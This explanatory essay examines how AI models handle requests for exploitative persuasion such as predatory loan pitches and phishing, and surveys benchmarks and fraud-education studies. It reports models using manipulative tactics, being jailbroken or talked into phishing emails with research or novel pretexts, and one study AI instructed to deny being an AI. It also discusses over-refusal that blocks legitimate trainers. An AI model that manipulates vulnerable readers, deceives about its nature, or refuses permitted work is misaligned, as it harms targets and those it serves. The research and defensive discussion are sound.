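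In the reinforcement learning stage, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers, each answer gets one score for helpfulness and another for safety. The reward is the two multiplied together. An unsafe answer earns little however helpful it is, and a refusal earns more if it offers the user a useful alternative. With invented scores, the lender's request might come out like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward | Reward if the safety policy has no rule on loan pitches |
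|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text with false deadline | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Polite refusal with a suggestion | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Version with total cost and no deadline | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The fairer version earns by far the highest reward under a policy that penalises exploitative pitches. In the last column, every answer gets a perfect safety score because the policy penalises none of them, and the exploitative text earns the highest reward. The method can steer a model towards the fairer version only if someone has written a rule that classes the exploitative one as unsafe.

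Yuan and colleagues found that their approach made models safer and more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe. Safety improved most on dual-use questions, such as those about biology, where a detailed answer is dangerous even though a general one is harmless. The danger of a persuasive message often depends on who reads it, so a grader that scores only the text will miss that danger.

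### Should a model police lawful business?

Payday lending is effectively illegal in New York and legal in Texas. Legislators in both states have weighed the harm to borrowers against their need for credit, and a lender in Dallas can fairly object to an unelected software company in San Francisco overruling the Texas legislature. If three or four developers supply most of the models that businesses use, and all of them refuse to write ads for payday loans, the effect could be similar to a ban, but lenders would have no hearing or right of appeal.

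In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, a programme that investigated banks handling payments for businesses the department considered prone to fraud, including payday lenders. Lawful lenders complained that banks were closing their accounts to avoid trouble, and the department ended the programme in 2017. A cautious developer could similarly deny service to lawful lenders by training its models to avoid anything that resembles a loan advertisement.

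On the other side, advertising agencies often turn down clients, and many copywriters will not work for tobacco companies. Legality is also a poor guide to what a writer should be willing to do, since lawmakers can take years to respond to a new sales tactic. A developer that lets its model write anything lawful is also making a choice, one that favours requesters over the people on their mailing lists.

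The comparison between a model and a human copywriter is weaker than it looks, because a copywriter who refuses a job on principle delays a lender by an afternoon, while the refusals of a model with hundreds of millions of users can shape an entire trade. This is a reason for developers to be predictable and modest about refusing whole categories of business, but it hardly applies to declining a single tactic such as a false deadline.

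Anthropic's policy roughly follows this division, since it restricts conduct, not industries. But the term "predatory lending" blurs the division, because a loan's terms can make it predatory however considerately the advertisement is worded. When the model has the loan's terms, it must decide whether a licensed product is too harmful to promote, which is the judgement critics don't want it to make. Developers could reduce the problem by publishing a few worked examples for lenders and bookmakers, so that those businesses would at least know the rule and could argue with it.

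### Tests of harmful persuasion

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing exploitation directly. Its framework, PersuSafety, covers six kinds of unethical persuasion task and 15 unethical strategies, such as deception and exploiting vulnerabilities. One model plays the persuader and another plays the person being persuaded in a conversation of several turns. An automated judge then checks the persuader's messages for the unethical strategies.

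The researchers tested whether each of eight models would refuse an unethical task, and what tactics it used when the goal was ethically neutral. They gave the simulated targets different personalities, such as anxious, gullible, emotionally sensitive or resilient, and varied whether the persuader knew the target's personality.

Most of the models failed to recognise some harmful tasks and used a range of unethical strategies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was good at refusing openly unethical tasks but still used unethical strategies in the conversations it took part in. A developer that measured only refusals would have missed those strategies. For sales messages, how a model behaves after accepting a task probably matters more than whether it refuses openly unethical ones, since few requesters say they want something unethical.

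PersuSafety used models as targets, and a model told to be gullible may be a poor imitation of a gullible person. The persuading model may also manipulate simulated people more than real ones, as Google DeepMind's model did. PersuSafety's results are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often they would manipulate real people.

The non-profit research group FAR.AI tested only whether a model will try to persuade. For *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues assembled 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories, ranging from harmless facts and opinions through conspiracy theories to plainly harmful acts such as joining a terrorist group. They instructed a model to persuade a simulated person on each topic, and an automated judge decided whether each message was an attempt to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeded. Many models frequently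 argued for harmful things, and jailbreaking, meaning tricks that get round a model's safety training, made some of them more likely to do so.

When FAR.AI repeated the test on newer models in early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had almost stopped attempting to persuade people on the most extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied in most cases and did worse than its predecessor. All three companies have since released newer models. The improvement at OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence that training can fix this kind of failure once someone measures it. But hardly anyone would defend the extreme topics, and a model can learn to refuse to recruit for terrorists without learning to refuse to pressure vulnerable people into taking out loans.

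Heiding and Lermen's study of phishing emails is one of the few tests in which the request itself specified a vulnerable audience. Before emailing their older volunteers, they tried four kinds of workaround on six leading models, and some of these worked on several models nearly every time. Reuters, which worked with them, also reported in 2025 that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok wrote an email to deceive older people when asked, then suggested making it more urgent. These requests were for fraud, which every developer already prohibits, so the results show weak enforcement of a clear rule rather than a lack of clarity in the rule.

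### Audits against developers' own rules

Other tests measure whether models do what their developers say they should. *SpecEval* (2025) is an automated audit of 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It breaks a developer's published specification into statements, generates prompts to test each one, and has models judge the answers. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84 percent on the version of Claude's constitution then in use. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent but did worse on some important statements, including the one against political manipulation.

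Each model was scored against its own developer's rules, so the two averages do not show that Claude behaved better than GPT-4.1. A company with vague or undemanding rules could score higher than either. OpenAI's low score on political manipulation is more informative, because that is its most explicit rule against exploiting an audience. If a model often breaks an explicit rule, there is little reason to expect it to follow a general commitment that covers commercial messages only by implication.

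OpenAI's own audit, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), uses 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each prompt comes with a short note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
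| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

A harmless answer can fail, so an 87 percent score doesn't mean that 13 percent of answers were harmful. In one test, the developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku and the user asks for three, so a model that writes three fails. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores are not weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur. With 596 prompts, the two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 Thinking, which had the top score, was also the grader, and it may have graded answers that resembled its own more leniently.

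Each clause has fewer than three prompts on average, so the results for any single clause are very rough. A clause with three prompts can score only 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. The prompts are also simple everyday ones, with no attempt to trick the model. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that OpenAI still states in the October 2026 version that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

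For vulnerable audiences, the bigger limitation is that a model could follow every clause of the October 2025 Model Spec and still write the lender's text. Neither audit measures how well OpenAI's account-level enforcement works.

### Lawful products and vulnerable readers

No published test appears to measure how models respond when a licensed business asks for a truthful-sounding pitch to people who are likely to be harmed by it. Most tests use plainly wrong goals, such as fraud or terrorism. The lender, the bookmaker and the mason all sell something legal, and their requests may contain nothing that would trigger a safety filter.

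Such a test would be easy to build. Researchers could ask each model for separate text messages promoting the same loan, at 3 percent a month, to the general public, to tenants in arrears, and to tenants chosen because they seldom compare prices. They could check whether each draft includes the total cost, an invented deadline, and a clear way to cancel. These are mostly matters of fact, so the scoring would depend much less on a judge model's assessment of manipulation.

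Comparing the audiences would show whether a model is more careful with tenants in arrears, treats them the same as the general public, or presses them harder because the brief suggests that pressure will work. If invented deadlines appeared in 10 percent of drafts for the general public and 20 percent of drafts for tenants, researchers would need about 200 drafts for each audience, which a model can write in minutes, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

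The test should also include the debt charity's request for a text to the same tenants. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by refusing to write to anyone in debt. In another version, testers could give an agent the lender's customer records and a target for new loans, then examine whom it chose to write to as well as what it wrote.

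## Writing predatory messages as examples for training and research

A researcher who wants to know whether models write exploitative loan offers has to ask them to write some. Fraud trainers, teachers and charities also have good reasons to request messages that a model should normally decline to write. An *example message* is a predatory message written to teach people about such messages, study them or detect them. Its wording can be identical to that of a message meant to take someone's savings.

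### What each use needs

Awareness training needs examples with recognisable cues, such as a false deadline or a request for a bank password, and an explanation of each cue. It also needs genuine messages for comparison, because someone who practises only on scams can get full marks by calling everything a scam.

Research on detection needs many more messages, in many styles, each labeled with the tactics it uses, because a filter trained only on prize letters will probably miss a fake invoice.

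Counter-messaging, or answering a claim that people are likely to see, needs only the claim and its rebuttal. For example, a debt charity's leaflet can quote a lender's monthly payment and print the loan's total cost beside it without reproducing the lender's text.

### Lessons about investment fraud

There is still little evidence that any of this protects people. A 2026 review, *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, describes psychological research on fraud, including preventive education, as "just emerging".

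Burke, Kieffer and colleagues ran one of the better experiments, reported in *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* (2022). According to their 2021 working paper, they randomly assigned nearly 2,000 American adults to watch a three-minute video, read the same material as text, or have no lesson. The lesson explained five techniques that fraudsters use, including promises of exorbitant returns and small gifts that make people feel obliged. Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in two frauds and one genuine product.

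People who had no lesson rated their interest in the frauds at 5.4 on average, slightly higher than their interest in the genuine product (5.1). The lesson reduced interest in the frauds by about 40 percent, to 3.0 for the text and 3.2 for the video. It also reduced interest in the genuine product, but only to 4.5 and 4.8, respectively.

Six months later, the effect of a single lesson had disappeared, while participants who had received a reminder after three months were still 9.5 percent less interested in the frauds than people who had no lesson. By then no group was noticeably warier of genuine investments, but every group still found the frauds more attractive than the genuine ones.

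The lessons also helped least among the third of participants with the lowest scores on cognitive tests, who needed them most. The reminder had almost no effect on this group, and those who had only read the text thought they were less likely to lose money in the frauds than similar people who had no lesson. A result for one subgroup may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rely on leaflets for people with cognitive decline.

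### Practising on fake messages

Inoculation shows people a weakened form of a deception and explains how it works, so that they can recognise it later. The Center for Retirement Research's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes* describes an experiment in which people who practised this way were significantly better at recognising scams days later. People who only read advice, including the warnings that the US Social Security Administration already distributes, did not improve.

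In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) tested a mobile game on 3,000 people in India. Players made choices in simulated scams, and after each one the game explained the tactics involved. A comparison group watched awareness videos and read safety tips, and a control group played an unrelated dinosaur game. Everyone then judged five scams and five genuine offers.

The scam game moderately improved people's ability to recognise scams, and the videos improved it less. The game's benefit was still there 21 days later. Both groups also became more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback, but this had worn off by the later test. The trial's plan was to retest only the people who had played the game or watched the videos, so part of their later scores could reflect practice at the test.

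Suspicion was a bigger problem in *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026), which asked 106 younger and 108 older adults to sort 24 emails, half of them scams, before and after training. One group read a list of warning signs, such as misspellings and urgency. Another read the list and then had to find the signs in three example scams.

| Group | Scams identified, before and after | Genuine emails identified, before and after |
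|---|---|---|
| No training | 70% → 67% | 65% → 63% |
| Read the warning signs | 74% → 80% | 60% → 54% |
| Practised on examples | 70% → 81% | 59% → 46% |

The group that practised on examples caught more scams but correctly identified fewer than half of the genuine emails. Its overall score fell from 64.5 to 63.5 percent. In both age groups, people became more likely to call an email a scam but no better at telling scams from genuine emails.

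Alberts and colleagues consider the extra caution useful, since it may protect people from fraud. But most people receive far more genuine messages than scams. At these rates, someone with ten scams in an inbox of 200 emails would catch about one more scam and reject about 25 more genuine emails. The second figure is too high, because everyday emails from friends are easier to recognise than the ones in the test. Still, some of the rejected messages would be important. A tenant who has learned to treat urgent texts about rent as scams may ignore a debt charity's accurate warning that her landlord is about to go to court.

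Training need not make people distrustful. In a laboratory experiment with small businesses in Nigeria, well-timed lessons about fraud increased trust in digital financial services (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024, *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*). Teaching people how to check a message, for example by calling the number on an earlier letter, may avoid needless suspicion, because checking can confirm genuine messages as well as expose fake ones.

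### Phishing exercises at a hospital

Participants in these experiments knew they were judging messages or learning about them. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied people who were busy with other work. Over eight months in 2023, UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees. Anyone who clicked a link saw a training page or, in the control group, an error message.

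Training reduced the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on one about a change to holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56 percent of staff had clicked at least once.

The hospital also tested a version of the training page that showed employees the email they had just fallen for, with its warning signs highlighted in red. This version did not work clearly better than generic advice, probably because few people read it. Half of those who saw it closed it within ten seconds.

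Among employees given interactive training with questions to answer, those who finished were 19 percent less likely to click on later fake emails than those who did not. The finishers may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues found no such benefit among people who finished a page of plain advice, which suggests that the interactive training itself helped. The trial measured only clicks on fake emails, so it does not show whether staff also began to ignore genuine ones.

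### AI that plays the scammer or the victim

A language model can act out an example so that learners can reply to it. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 144 adults aged 50 and over at a community centre in China. Everyone first read about common fraud tactics. Some then chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as it played a scammer. Others chatted with it as it played a victim, and tried to talk the victim out of falling for a scam. A third group read a finished scam conversation, and the control group did nothing more.

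Participants then picked out the tactics in new scam conversations. Those who had chatted with the scammer or advised the victim did better than the control group, but those who had only read a conversation did not clearly do better. A person's group accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in how people ranked on the test, a fairly large effect.

A month later, Deng and colleagues found no difference between the groups. Scores in the trained groups had barely changed, while the control group's had risen a little, so the result does not mean that people had forgotten what they learned. Only 84 people returned, with as few as 17 in a group, so the follow-up could easily have missed a real difference. The test also had no genuine messages, so it could not show whether participants had become better judges or just more suspicious.

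Advising a victim showed people more of the tactics than facing a scammer did, because those who sensibly lost interest in the scammer's offer ended the conversation early. All three planned tactics appeared in 90 percent of conversations with the victim but only 35 percent of those with the scammer. Giving advice may also be less distressing than facing another scammer for someone who has already lost money to fraud.

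All these experiments used examples of fraud, and none taught people to recognise a lawful, truthful offer that exploits them. Lessons about misspellings and fake addresses would be useless for spotting such an offer. The payday lender's envelopes that showed total fees in dollars are closer to what borrowers need.

### Synthetic messages for detectors

Researchers who build scam detectors can collect real messages, but these often contain victims' personal details and quickly go out of date. Models can write examples to use instead. In *PsyScam* (2025), a benchmark for recognising the psychological techniques in scams, researchers had several models generate scam-like messages to help develop detection systems.

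If a model wrote all the predatory messages in a dataset and people wrote all the genuine ones, a detector could get a perfect score by recognising the model's style. It would then flag a debt charity's AI-written messages and miss those a loan shark wrote himself. The dataset therefore needs genuine messages by the same model on the same subjects. Roy and colleagues took a similar approach to their test questions, drafting scam and genuine versions of more than 40 storylines.

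Someone has to check that each message matches its label, because a model asked for a manipulative message may write one that is merely dull. For lawful products such as loans, each record should also include the audience and the terms, because the text alone may not show whether a message is exploitative.

### Making an example harder to misuse

Someone can use a handout from a fraud class as a real scam by deleting the heading and sending it. A generic prize letter adds very little to what a fraudster already has, but a message selected because it fools older people is more useful to him. For a trial that Reuters and its academic partner ran with 108 older volunteers, reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work. That was reasonable for an experiment on whether such emails get clicks, but a class doesn't need the most effective emails.

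Several design choices make an example less useful to a fraudster, usually at a modest cost to the learner or researcher.

| Choice | What it makes harder | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory notes inside the text | Copying and sending it unchanged | The message looks less realistic |
| An invented organisation | Borrowing a real bank's reputation | Learners don't see how criminals imitate their own bank |
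| No working links or contact details | Collecting replies or payments | Detectors lose a useful clue |
| Excerpts in place of a full sequence | Using it as a script | Learners may miss how pressure builds |
| No tuning to a real person or mailing list | Targeting those people | Less practice with personalised scams |

None of these measures is a strong barrier on its own. Another model could remove the notes in seconds, and a fraudster can insert his own link. Together, they leave him with a generic message in which he has to change the names, fill in the missing details and adapt the text, which is not much easier than writing one from scratch.

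Trainers can avoid most of the problems with example scam messages. If they invent a company name, they can do a quick search to make sure that no real company uses it. If the lesson is about criminals who imitate a particular bank, the bank can supply or approve the examples. Trainers can replace a link with a label such as "link to a payment page", which gives learners the information they need, and researchers can record the type of link without keeping its address. Roy and colleagues divide a scam into a hook, an interaction and a closure, so a trainer could show a few lines from each stage and summarise the rest. For personalised scams, a class can use a fictional person with an invented history.

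When a model acts out a scam live, nobody can edit its words beforehand. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4o a fixed list of tactics for each conversation and told it to use no others. A researcher also sat with each participant, ready to stop the session if the model strayed from the list.

### An annotated loan offer

A debt adviser might ask a model for an example of a predatory message to use in a class for tenants. The model could write a short text from an invented lender, split into four parts with a note after each.

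| Part of the message | Note for the class |
|---|---|
| Opens by mentioning overdue rent | The lender may have chosen you because you are in arrears |
| Gives a monthly payment and no total | Multiply the payment by the number of months |
| Says the offer ends tonight | Ask what would change tomorrow |
| Ends with a blank box marked "application link" | Call a free advice line before you apply |

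The adviser can put the debt charity's text next to the predatory example. Both mention the rent and a deadline, so the class has to work out why only one deadline is real. This should discourage people from treating every urgent message as a trick.

This example would be almost useless to a fraudster because notes interrupt it and it has no link, named lender or loan terms. The class still learns nearly as much from it. A realistic version without notes might make a better final test, but the adviser could instead use a real advertisement that one of the tenants has received.

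### When a requester says it is for research

Anyone can claim to be a trainer, so the claim by itself should barely change a model's estimate of whether a request is predatory. In 2025, Reuters tested six chatbots, which mostly refused openly fraudulent requests but often helped when told the email was for research or a novel. The results were also inconsistent. Gemini refused one journalist who claimed to be a phishing researcher, then helped another with a similar request on the same day.

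The reporters had a kind of research purpose, and they sent their test emails only to people who had agreed to take part. But a fraudster could have typed the same words, and a model that relied on those words would have helped him too.

Asking whether the requested format fits the stated purpose is more useful. For example, after one tester mentioned a novel, Meta AI wrote two emails with link placeholders, which a novelist does not need.

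OpenAI uses shoplifting to illustrate a related point in its Model Spec. The model should decline to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but help a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for. The shopkeeper could be lying, and the two answers would contain some of the same facts. But a shopkeeper needs a list of methods with ways to prevent them, and that list is less convenient for a thief than direct tips.

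The comparison with persuasive messages is imperfect because a thief who has read the list still has to go into a shop and steal something, whereas a complete scam message is ready to use. The closest equivalent to the shopkeeper's list is a list of scam tactics and ways to respond to them, which a model can safely give to almost anyone. When someone asks for a complete message without notes, the model should look more closely at what they plan to do with it.

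| Stated purpose | Request that fits | Request that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness class | A few annotated examples and some genuine messages | Fifty clean versions with a space for each reader's name |
| Detection research | Varied messages with labels, plus genuine ones | Only the versions most likely to get a payment |
| Leaflet answering a claim | The claim and a rebuttal | A full sales pitch with no rebuttal |

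A request that doesn't fit its stated purpose may still be honest. Someone who studies how persuasive AI can be may need the strongest versions, and many volunteers who run classes have never thought about what a good example looks like. A model can offer a version that suits the purpose and explain why. An honest trainer will usually welcome notes on the example, but someone who asks for the notes to be removed and then for a working link is no longer asking for training material.

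Phishing exercises are the hardest case, because a security team needs unannotated emails that look exactly like an attack. At one hospital, the team used a specialist training company's platform and set the email system to let the exercise through. When staff got a setting wrong, the system quarantined nearly all of one group's test emails. A team that controls its own email filters rarely needs wording designed to get past them, so a request for such wording fits an attack better than an ordinary exercise. For other phishing requests, a developer can learn more from checking who the customer is than from the text the customer requests.

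### What refusals cost trainers and researchers

Dave Willner, former head of OpenAI's trust and safety team, told Reuters that models should decline requests for phishing emails. He also said that models often reject legitimate requests and answer illegitimate ones. A rule of always declining would at least be predictable, and it would prevent people from getting around a refusal by inventing a research project.

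The same rule would turn away a volunteer who teaches fraud awareness at a seniors' club. She probably can't afford professional materials and may fall back on a list of tips, which the experiments suggest is less effective than practice. Her loss may be small, since even the better kinds of training have had modest or short-lived effects. But refusing her would achieve very little, because an annotated example would help her teach and be of little use to a fraudster.

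Safeguards against writing scams can also hinder research on them. In the *PsyScam* experiments, only OpenAI's newest reasoning models at the time consistently refused to write scam content. *PsyScam* cites this as a reason for other developers to add similar safeguards, even though they would have obstructed its own experiments. If every careful developer followed that advice, datasets would contain messages only from models with weak safeguards. Detectors might then be worse at recognising messages that criminals obtain by tricking models with stronger ones.

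Developers could reduce this problem by giving vetted researchers access to models that refuse less, provided the researchers keep complete messages in controlled storage and publish only labels or excerpts. Universities would qualify more easily than small charities, but small charities seldom need thousands of messages.

### Consent and debriefing

Researchers who send simulated scams have to decide how much to tell participants beforehand, since a full warning changes what the study measures. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested an AI system that warns people during a simulated phone scam. The researchers told participants in advance that they might hear either a scam or a legitimate notice from a prosecutor. This probably made them more suspicious than people who get such a call unexpectedly.

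The volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' study agreed to take part and to have their chats recorded, but learned only in a debriefing that one of their two chat partners was an AI. The researchers had instructed the AI to deny being one if asked. They call this authorised deception, a term that usually means participants agreed in advance to let researchers withhold some details.

According to ABA Banking Journal, the people Yu and colleagues contacted while posing as an invented government agency had agreed to take part in research on the chronic conditions of ageing. That consent may not have covered receiving a false warning about their benefits. The main defence of the experiment is that warning participants specifically about the deception would have spoiled it, and that studies based on people's own reports of fraud may miss much of the problem. This defence is stronger when the researchers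 take no money, keep no sensitive information and explain the deception promptly.

The hospital's employees knew that phishing exercises took place but not when. Their only debriefing was a training page that some of them saw after clicking. The university's review board did not class the analysis as research on human subjects, because the hospital had already collected the data and removed people's names. An employer can reasonably run such tests on staff who handle medical records, provided that the results don't affect their jobs, and the hospital assured its staff that they wouldn't. Sending unannounced scams to pensioners at home would be much harder to justify, because they have no IT department to call if a message frightens them.

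Deng and colleagues' approach is a better model for research with vulnerable people. Participants knew that the session was about online fraud and could stop at any time. The researchers didn't tell them beforehand that an AI would be involved, but explained this afterwards. Meeting everyone in person takes time, but it lets researchers notice when someone is confused or upset.

Debriefing can fail when a participant has a poor memory. She may remember the letter about her benefits but forget a researcher's explanation that it was false. Researchers can leave a written explanation, call again a few days later and, if she agrees, tell a relative. They can also choose a less alarming story, since an experiment on whether people check the sender does not have to threaten anyone's income.

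A realistic free-bet offer can act as a cue to gamble for compulsive gamblers even if they know it is fake, so explaining the example may not undo its effect. A support group can discuss how these offers work without showing its members one.
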